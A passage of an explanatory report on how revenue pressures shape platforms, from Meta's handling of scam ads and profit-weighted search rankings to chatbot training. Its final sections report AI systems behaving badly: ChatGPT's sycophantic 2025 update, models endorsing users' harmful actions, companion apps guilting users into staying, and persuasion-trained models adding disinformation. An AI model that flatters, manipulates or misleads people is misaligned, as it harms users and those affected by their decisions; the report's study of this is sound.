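| 80% | $400 million | $347 million |
| 50% | $1.6 billion | $1.13 billion |

Suppose the team concludes that 80% is the right threshold. With a limit of $135 million, it can lower the threshold only to about 89%, which leaves more than $200 million of fraudulent advertising on the platform.

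Better detection wouldn't solve this. Even if every one of these fraudsters scored above 95%, banning them all would cost far more than $135 million. The manager's limit counted lost revenue from scam ads as well as from harmless ads blocked by mistake, so once the team reached it, more accurate software would block fewer honest businesses but wouldn't remove more fraud.

The auction makes the limit less strict than it looks, because another ad usually takes the banned ad's place. Suppose a scam ad scores 0.30, two honest ads score 0.22 and 0.20, and none gets any points for quality. Meta earns 22 cents per showing from the scammer, who has to beat the first honest ad. Without the scammer, that honest ad wins and pays 20 cents, so Meta loses only 2 cents. If staff measured losses after replacement, $135 million could cover many bans. Even so, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from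 just the scam ads that staff thought carried higher legal risk.

### Safeguards that Meta tested and limited

The documents also record decisions in which staff had evidence that a safeguard worked and weighed it against its cost. In December 2025, Reuters reported on one such decision, about whether to require every advertiser to prove its identity. Meta's tests showed that this verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Staff estimated that introducing it everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

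In Taiwan, regulators changed that calculation by threatening to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff worked out that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company complied. Taiwan's government later reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96%, though it had also introduced its own detection system and other measures. Meta then recovered much of the revenue by showing many of the blocked ads more often in other countries. Staff acknowledged that this moved the harm to those countries too.

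Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. He also said that advertisers Meta considered verified now brought in 70% of its revenue.

Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and staff calculated that about 19% of it came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. A document from late 2024 linked the decision to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

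In May 2025 Meta staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with the special protections that Meta gives its Chinese partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the total. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

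These exchanges are much stronger evidence of a commercial motive than the 95% threshold, because staff gave revenue as the reason. However, Reuters chose which documents to describe, and some of them record efforts to reduce fraud. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Both sets of evidence are consistent with Meta wanting less fraud but limiting how fast it would give up the income.

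### Lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Three American users sued Meta in September 2026, claiming that its AI tools had helped scammers create and target ads, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what advertisers do. In an earlier case, a judge refused to dismiss similar claims on that ground because, if they were true, Meta had played too large a part in creating the ads for that protection to apply. The judge later dismissed the case, ruling that federal securities law overrode the claims.

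In October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. The state wants Meta to give up its profits from those ads. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads over the past year. Meta also wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*.

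On 3 December the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says that users in the EU saw millions of deceptive ads billions of times. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the risk had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual assessments. EU officials are also asking whether Meta's business model discourages it from acting firmly, according to Antena 3's *Uniunea Europeană acuză Meta că nu își protejează utilizatorii de reclamele înșelătoare*. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and can still contest them.

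If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual global revenue. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. In 2024, Meta staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion and concluded that any settlement would almost certainly cost less than the company earned from the riskiest scam ads in six months. A fine near the maximum would exceed the $7 billion a year they estimated Meta earned from higher-risk scam ads.

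## When search and shopping results favour what pays

Most online ads carry a label, so people can tell that someone paid for them. A company can also let income influence its ordinary search results and recommendations, and users usually have no way of knowing when it does.

### How profit changes the order

Suppose a shop sells two kettles, and customers who search for one consider only the first result.

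| | Chance of purchase | Profit per sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | 10% | $4 | $0.40 |
| Kettle B | 5% | $12 | $0.60 |

Kettle A comes first if the shop ranks by relevance, using the chance of purchase as a proxy, but kettle B comes first if the shop multiplies that chance by the profit per sale. For every 1,000 customers, putting B first earns the shop $600 instead of $400, but only 50 people buy a kettle instead of 100. The shop would still earn more overall by putting A first if each of the 50 lost buyers would have brought in more than $4 of profit on later visits.

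The order can flip only because the kettles earn different amounts. If both earned $4, ranking by expected profit would give the same order as ranking by relevance. A marketplace that charges the same flat fee on every sale therefore has less reason to steer customers than a shop whose margins vary widely.

De Biasio and colleagues collected several formulas that limit how far profit can override relevance. One sets a minimum chance of purchase. With a minimum of 6%, kettle B drops out and A comes first again. Another takes a weighted average,

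score = δ × (chance of purchase) + (1 − δ) × profit,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop divides each profit by $20, the most it earns on any product, to put profits on the same scale as the chances. Kettle A then comes first only if δ is above about 0.89. At 0.8, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.16, but a toaster with a $20 profit scores 0.20 even if nobody searching for a kettle would ever buy it. A shop that uses this average needs a minimum relevance as well.

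De Biasio and colleagues warn that a platform whose formula rewards high margins could also push sellers to raise their prices.

### What Uber Eats rewards

Companies rarely publish the weights they give to money. An exception is Uber Eats, the food delivery service, whose system Wang, Tao and Zhang (2024), in *Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace*, describe in detail. It ranks restaurants on the app's home page by

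score = *c* + 0.6*cr* + 0.002*cb* + 1.3*e*.

Here *c* is the chance that the customer orders from the restaurant, *r* is the chance that someone who orders will order again within 28 days, and *b* is the expected size of the order in dollars. The last term, *e*, measures the uncertainty about a restaurant and helps new restaurants get noticed. The formula favours large orders rather than high margins, but Uber takes a fixed share of what customers pay, so larger orders bring it more revenue.

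The weight on order size looks tiny and is fairly small in practice. For example, a noodle bar might have a 5% chance of an order and a typical order of $20, while a steakhouse has a 2.5% chance and a typical order of $60. This example assumes that half the customers of each would order again, and it leaves out the last term.

| Weight on order size | Noodle bar | Steakhouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.036 |
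| 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.183 |

With Uber's weight, the noodle bar scores well above the steakhouse. The steakhouse's larger orders raise its score by only about 6%, so order size mostly matters when the customer is almost equally likely to choose either restaurant. With a weight of 0.1, the steakhouse scores higher despite being half as popular.

Uber tested the system for 28 days in June 2019 on 2% of its customers worldwide. Compared with the previous system, which ranked only by the chance of an order, it raised that chance by 0.5%, the average order by 0.5% and the share of customers who ordered again within two weeks by 0.7%. Wang, Tao and Zhang put the gain at $1.5 million a week in revenue. But the new system also had a better way of comparing single restaurants with rows of them, such as "Popular near you". That change alone was worth $1.1 million a week in a separate test, while the extra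 objectives alone were worth $1.3 million. The gains overlap, so the $1.5 million can't all be attributed to the extra objectives.

The team also tried larger weights on order size. With a weight of 0.01, the average order grew by 2.2% and the chance of an order fell by 0.8%, which together imply about 1.4% more spending per visit. Uber still chose 0.002, because it considered the chance of an order its most important measure and would accept only a drop too small to detect.

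At 0.1, the policy backfired. The average order shrank by 0.4%, customers scrolled further and searched more, and new customers were 2.7% less likely to return. The team's explanation is that the page filled up with expensive restaurants, so regular customers went looking for cheaper ones and new customers concluded that they couldn't afford the service.

All three researchers worked for Uber at the time, and Uber could remove confidential figures from the paper. But the result is plausible, and a company trying to make itself look good would not invent the failed test. The main gap is that customers weren't asked whether they were satisfied. The team had no easy way to get clean data on satisfaction, so it left survey answers out of the formula and used repeat orders as a proxy.

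### A warning from Google's founders

A search engine has a more awkward problem than a shop, because most useful results earn it nothing. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote about this in 1998, before they had any advertisers. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* describes a prototype they had built at Stanford. An appendix notes that one of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page thought a search engine would have trouble justifying such a result to phone companies that advertised on it. They expected search engines funded by ads to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

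They also saw that better results could reduce the need for ads, since someone who finds the right shop in the ordinary results has less reason to click on its ad.

Google later chose advertising anyway, but kept its search and ads teams apart so that search engineers wouldn't have to think about revenue. Emails from the US government's monopoly case against Google show that this separation came under strain in early 2019.

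### The 2019 "code yellow"

On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler and a colleague in Google's ads business declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well short of its target. In their message, preserved in Fisher and Dischler's *search revenue code yellow* (2019), they said this was because people were making fewer searches than forecast, changes meant to raise revenue were running slightly late, and some advertisers were spending less. They asked the search team and the team behind Chrome, Google's browser, to help find out why there were fewer searches than forecast. The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the changes meant to raise it were on track.

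In Gomes, Fox and Thakur's *Getting ridiculous* (2019), an email thread that began on 1 February, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, and two colleagues discussed pressure from finance staff to promise more daily users. Nick Fox compared Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. He wrote that the ads team worked on the price and thought the search team wasn't doing enough to raise the quantity, meaning the number of searches.

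That target worried Shashi Thakur. He compared search to a shopping mall whose owners want people to return often but finish each visit quickly. If Google gets better at answering questions, people need fewer searches to finish a task. He expected them to come back more often as a result, but only in the long run. A team with a target for this year's searches would have to give up some of the work on improving answers.

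On 6 February Gomes wrote that search was "getting too close to the money". He was happy to aim for more users and more searches, and to help investigate why searches had fallen, but he didn't want his team to be responsible for lost revenue. He added that he could be persuaded either way, so he was voicing a worry more than flatly refusing.

The code yellow ended in mid-March, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report on the trial. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, praised the engineers' work but told Gomes that the shortage of searches continued and would need "drastic steps". Gomes drafted a reply saying that Google could easily get more searches by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. If one search in ten contains a typo and everyone who makes one has to search again, searches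 would rise by 10%.

Gomes never sent the draft to Raghavan. He testified that he had been describing things Google would never do, and that he "did not care for queries as a metric". The two men met and agreed to measure groups of searches instead of counting individual ones. This was a sensible change, since five attempts to find one answer would no longer count as five successes if Google grouped them correctly.

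### What Google changed, and what outsiders have inferred

A second thread, from that spring, shows the pressure on particular product decisions. About seven months earlier, Chrome had changed its address bar in a way that reduced Google searches. By the end of April, managers were discussing whether to undo the change. In Dischler's *Important SQV Update* (2019), Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team wrote that they all agreed undoing it would be worse for users. Some people in a test of the old version had reported it as a bug.

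Sabharwal offered to immediately launch two improvements to Chrome's search suggestions that had increased searches in tests, and to experiment with placing suggestions higher in the address bar. On 3 May Dischler replied that this wouldn't be enough to meet the quarter's revenue target. He asked the group to reconsider undoing the change, or to find quick adjustments that would increase searches. He added that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive", but he didn't want staff to hear that they were doing any of this "because the Ads team needs revenue".

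Dischler's request for "ranking tweaks" probably referred to the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar, which was the ranking under discussion in the email thread. After the emails became public, Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, presented the request as the ads team pushing for changes to Google's ordinary search results, which is also possible but less likely.

The thread ends with Dischler's questions and doesn't show whether Google undid the change. None of these emails shows Google making its ordinary results worse to get more searches. Gomes left his post about a year later, and Raghavan eventually ran both search and ads. Some critics conclude from this that the ads side won and that results got worse because of it. The order of events fits that explanation, but the job changes may have had other causes.

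Google replied at the trial that neither its ads systems nor the ads it shows for a search affect ordinary results. This may well be true, but it is a claim about the ranking formula, and the emails are mostly about targets and launches. Sabharwal wrote that, in hindsight, Chrome would probably have held back its address bar change until it could offset the lost searches with gains elsewhere. This means managers would have delayed an improvement for users because it reduced searches, which is good evidence of commercial influence on the product.

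### Amazon and the irrelevant ads

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes a more serious accusation against Amazon. In September 2023 the FTC and 17 states sued the company, alleging that it illegally maintained a monopoly. In the complaint, they say that Amazon's search results include ads that have little to do with what the shopper typed, and that Amazon's staff called these ads "defects". They allege that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more of them because the ads brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales by annoying shoppers.

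Invented numbers can illustrate the alleged calculation. Suppose an irrelevant ad at the top of the page earns Amazon an average of 8 cents per search. It also pushes the best result down the page, so one shopper in 200 gives up on a purchase that would have earned Amazon $6. The lost sales cost Amazon 3 cents per search, so it gains 5 cents by making its results worse. That gain could shrink or disappear if disappointed shoppers left for good, and a shop with strong rivals would expect to lose more customers this way. This is why the FTC's claim about the ads is tied to its claim about monopoly.

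Amazon denies breaking the law and has said the FTC is wrong on the facts. In 2024 the judge allowed the federal claims to proceed. At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the ruling is not a finding that Amazon knowingly made its results worse. The judge later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

### Cheaper songs on Spotify

A subscription service can also gain by recommending content that costs it less. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) cites work by Bourreau and Gaudin showing how a platform may favour the suppliers of such content.

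Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels offer Spotify that kind of saving. They choose songs to promote, and Spotify becomes more likely to recommend those songs in features such as Radio and Autoplay, which automatically queue songs. There is no upfront fee, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties that the songs earn in those features. A label therefore needs about 43% more plays there to break even, because 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1.

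The trade can make sense for a new band that nobody would otherwise hear. But if every song gets the same boost, none gains an advantage, and every rights holder has still given up 30% of those royalties. A label that withdrew alone would lose plays to the others, so they may all stay in a scheme that leaves them worse off.

The effect on listeners depends on the size of the boost, which Spotify hasn't published. In November 2025 a subscriber filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York, claiming that Discovery Mode was a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. She argued that listeners reasonably expect recommendations to reflect their taste, and that Spotify doesn't tell them which songs have been promoted. Spotify denied the claims.

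### What outsiders can measure

Researchers without access to a company's ranking formula can compare similar products and see which ones the company ranks higher. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay did this for *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), using a browser extension to record what shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands appeared higher in the results than other products with similar observable features. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products had.

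Matthias Hunold and colleagues (2020) found that hotels tended to rank lower on a booking site if they charged less elsewhere, such as on their own websites. A booking site has a commercial reason to rank these hotels lower, because it earns no commission when a guest finds the cheaper price and books there. As a result, guests may miss a good hotel that they could book for less elsewhere.

Both studies can show that a ranking favours certain products, but the reason is harder to establish. Amazon may know that its own brands arrive faster or that fewer customers return them, and a booking site may have learnt that its users don't book hotels that are cheaper elsewhere. A ranking based only on the chance of purchase could then produce some of the same pattern.

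Favoured placement can also be good for buyers. A shop's own brand may have a high margin because it costs less to make, and if it also sells for less than the famous brand, a ranking that favours profit will save customers money. Fletcher and colleagues cite work by Aridor and Gonçalves on when a platform that favours its own products leaves people better off overall. Paid placement can also bring attention to newcomers, as it did in Sahni and Zhang's search engine experiment. When Uber Eats gave new restaurants exposure, their share of orders roughly doubled, with no measurable drop in how often customers ordered. Those restaurants didn't have to pay for the exposure, however, and a platform that charges for it will favour the newcomers with the most money to spend.

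## How user approval and retention enter chatbot training

A feed ranks existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its developer has to train it in advance to write answers that score well. Someone has to decide what earns a high score, and many developers reward answers that people like. This can lead to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

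### From pairs of answers to a reward

Developers start with a model that has learnt to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a reward signal scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

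People can't score every answer by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, summarise the standard method, in which paid raters rank several answers to the same prompt. For a pair of answers, A and B, a common formula is

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

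where *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards. Equal rewards mean an even split. If raters choose A 60% of the time, A's reward has to be about 0.41 higher than B's.

Reinforcement learning can greatly exaggerate this difference. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training worked perfectly, the odds of the model writing A rather than B would become

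new odds = old odds × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β).

Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to write a flattering answer or a candid one, and that raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of the flattering answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

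### Where commercial data can enter

The choice of raters affects which answers are rewarded. A developer can tell paid raters to mark down flattery, but a user may click the thumbs-up button just because an answer pleased them. Users' clicks also cost much less than paid ratings. Irvine and colleagues note that paid raters may have to rank tens of thousands of answers for each system.

A developer also has to decide how much weight to give each reward signal. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights serve much the same purpose as those in a feed's ranking formula.

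Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' clicks scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the click signal makes up 20% of the total score, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The change happens once the click signal makes up more than a third of the total.

Usage data can affect the model even if the developer never uses it as a reward. Before a release, OpenAI A/B tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. As with changes to a feed, a company that releases whichever version brings people back most often is selecting for retention. Managers can still overrule the test, so the data's influence also depends on who makes the final decision.

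### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

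The update generally scored well on OpenAI's test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe those signals in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Staff called the best performer HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praise the user,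 but the company released it.

The claim that return visits influenced the decision comes only from unnamed employees and doesn't appear in OpenAI's own accounts. But in both versions, favourable user data outweighed staff doubts. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is somewhat sympathetic to OpenAI. It estimates that the company had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before the release, and notes that relying on a tester's feeling that something is off can seem risky.

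Many users complained as soon as the update came out. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI also said it would test models for sycophancy before launch, and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B test results were good. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. These changes are sensible, though a rival, Anthropic, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

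The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI made a mistake rather than knowingly choosing to flatter people. But its release process made the mistake likely, because the company could measure approval and return visits precisely and had only a few people's impressions to weigh against them.

### Pressure to bring users back

The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The reason was technical as well as commercial, but the decision left users with a chatbot that OpenAI knew was too agreeable.

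In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It was less validating than its predecessor and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models, and the Stanford lab's director said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

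Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid".

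OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattery, by giving better answers or adding new features. A spokeswoman said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI has pledged not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but someone who visits for two minutes every day counts as one daily user, the same as someone who stays for three hours. A company can therefore keep that pledge and still train for retention.

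Average usage can also hide serious harm to a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but only about 70 people in an A/B test with 100,000 users. If all 70 came back more often because the chatbot encouraged their delusions, the test would record a tiny improvement in retention.

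The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The reporting can't show how many of these crises the chatbot caused, and they can't all be due to HH, which was available for only a few days. In an earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may cause these outcomes, or people who are already struggling may turn to ChatGPT more.

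### How often chatbots take the user's side

Other chatbots besides ChatGPT are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that, on average, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The researchers used three collections of text. The first had 3,027 requests for advice, each with a human reply for comparison. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had behaved badly, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear position.

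For the first and third collections, another language model judged whether each answer endorsed the user's action, and the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = endorsements / (endorsements + rejections).

This rate leaves out answers that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the rate doesn't mean that nearly half of all answers praised the user. The researchers got similar results when they counted the unclear answers in other ways.

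The Reddit comparison has a different weakness. The researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned, so the human approval rate was zero by design, though a fair-minded outsider would probably side with a few of the writers. The finding held when the researchers compared the models with paid participants instead.

The exact rates are also out of date. Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint of the same paper, and several of the models were already old. They also tested GPT-5, but their version of GPT-4o came before the April update, so the problem was not limited to one bad release.

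### Why a company might leave flattery alone

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which most observers would say they were wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who discussed a real conflict with a supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who talked to a critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. When people wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

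People still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the supportive chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. If a company ran this comparison as an A/B test and measured only whether users approved of the replies and intended to return, it would launch the sycophantic version.

The company might also never notice the harm in its data, because the test doesn't include other people affected, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology. The user may not notice either, since many participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". If customers can't see a defect, competition gives companies little reason to fix it.

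This incentive may be weaker in practice than the experiment suggests. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather hear support than condemnation, but a company could also offer a chatbot that kindly points out the other person's side. The researchers did not test a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

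The higher likelihood of returning is also based on what people said they intended to do after one conversation. In the live experiment, it rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, or 13%, which doesn't mean that 13% more people would come back. People might enjoy the flattery at first and gradually lose interest, as with clickbait. HH reportedly brought more people back daily, which supports the researchers' conclusion, but only for the length of an A/B test.

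### Rewarding longer conversations

Some companies have trained their chatbots directly for engagement. Chai runs an app where people talk to AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine and colleagues, most of whom worked at Chai, didn't want to pay people to rank answers, so they built a reward model from users' behaviour.

In the simplest version, an answer counts as good if the user replies and bad if the conversation ends there. The reward model learns to predict which will happen. When a user sends a message, the chatbot writes four answers, and the app shows the one with the highest predicted chance of a reply. The chatbot doesn't change, so this is selection among answers rather than reinforcement learning, but it still favours answers that keep people talking.

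The team also tried a reward for answers that users didn't ask the app to regenerate, and a combination of the two. They gave each version to at least 10,000 new users and compared the results with those from the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
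| The user won't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing conversations lengthened them the most, but the reward for avoiding answers that people disliked improved retention twice as much. A company that used conversation length as a proxy for retention would have chosen the reward that improved retention least of the three. These results are approximate, because the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points and the paper still has placeholders for some missing numbers.

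*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar divergence in data from Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. Users who had the longest conversations tended to have fewer conversations. This is only a correlation, and people may have had one long conversation out of curiosity and then lost interest.

Irvine and colleagues treated long conversations as a sign that people were enjoying themselves. But as with Pinterest's "rabbit holes", long sessions and return visits can't show whether users were better off.

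### Companions that resist a goodbye

A reward for replies favours messages that keep users talking when they want to leave. A user probably won't answer "Goodnight, sleep well", so the reward model gives it a low score. It would give a much higher score to "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you".

Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used one of six tactics to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

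These tactics work, at least briefly. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That multiple is so large partly because people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed because they were curious or angry, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment explained the effect. Continuing a conversation therefore does not necessarily mean that people are enjoying themselves.

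Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, so they have a financial reason to keep people talking. But the study doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained the companions to resist goodbyes. Language models learn from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay, and Chai trained its chatbot on novels because ordinary conversations had made it bland. The financial incentive may have more influence on whether a company keeps the behaviour after noticing it than on how the behaviour arose.

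De Freitas and colleagues also found a commercial reason to stop using manipulative goodbyes. The messages made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, and more likely to think the company should be legally liable. These effects were strongest for needy or coercive messages. A company that measured only what users did in the next few minutes would miss them.

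### Training to win customers and votes

A company can also train a model to persuade other people on its behalf. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* using two small models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model being trained wrote two messages and the audience picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version of the method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. Its instructions were to stay truthful throughout.

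The table shows the results for this version. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model no more than the original. The last two columns show how often a separate model flagged sales pitches for misrepresenting the product and other messages for disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
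| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80.

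El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 189% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts. That increase is large, but some others are tiny. Across 1,024 test products, only about four more of Qwen's sales pitches contained misrepresentation, and the audience barely preferred the new pitches. For Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell while popularity rose, so winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

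The sales result partly carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But these people only read the pitches. Someone who bought the watch case and found it wasn't silicone could return it and leave a bad review, and a company that trained on returns as well as sales would have a reason to penalise the false claim.

### When accuracy pays better

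The main argument against expecting chatbots to become steadily more flattering is that people use them to write code, check calculations and plan journeys, and notice when the answers don't work. OpenAI's decision to keep GG for its maths and coding suggests that it thought accuracy was worth a lot to its business. The reaction to HH shows that obvious flattery can also embarrass a company.

Business customers should be even less tolerant of sycophancy. A firm that uses a chatbot to review contracts loses money whenever the chatbot approves a bad one. Companies that pay per token, or small piece of text, should also object, since they don't want to pay for compliments. This reasoning is plausible, but it would be stronger with evidence that businesses had changed supplier because of sycophancy. Pressure from business customers also offers little protection to someone asking whether they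 were right to shout at their sister, because no test will show that the answer was wrong.

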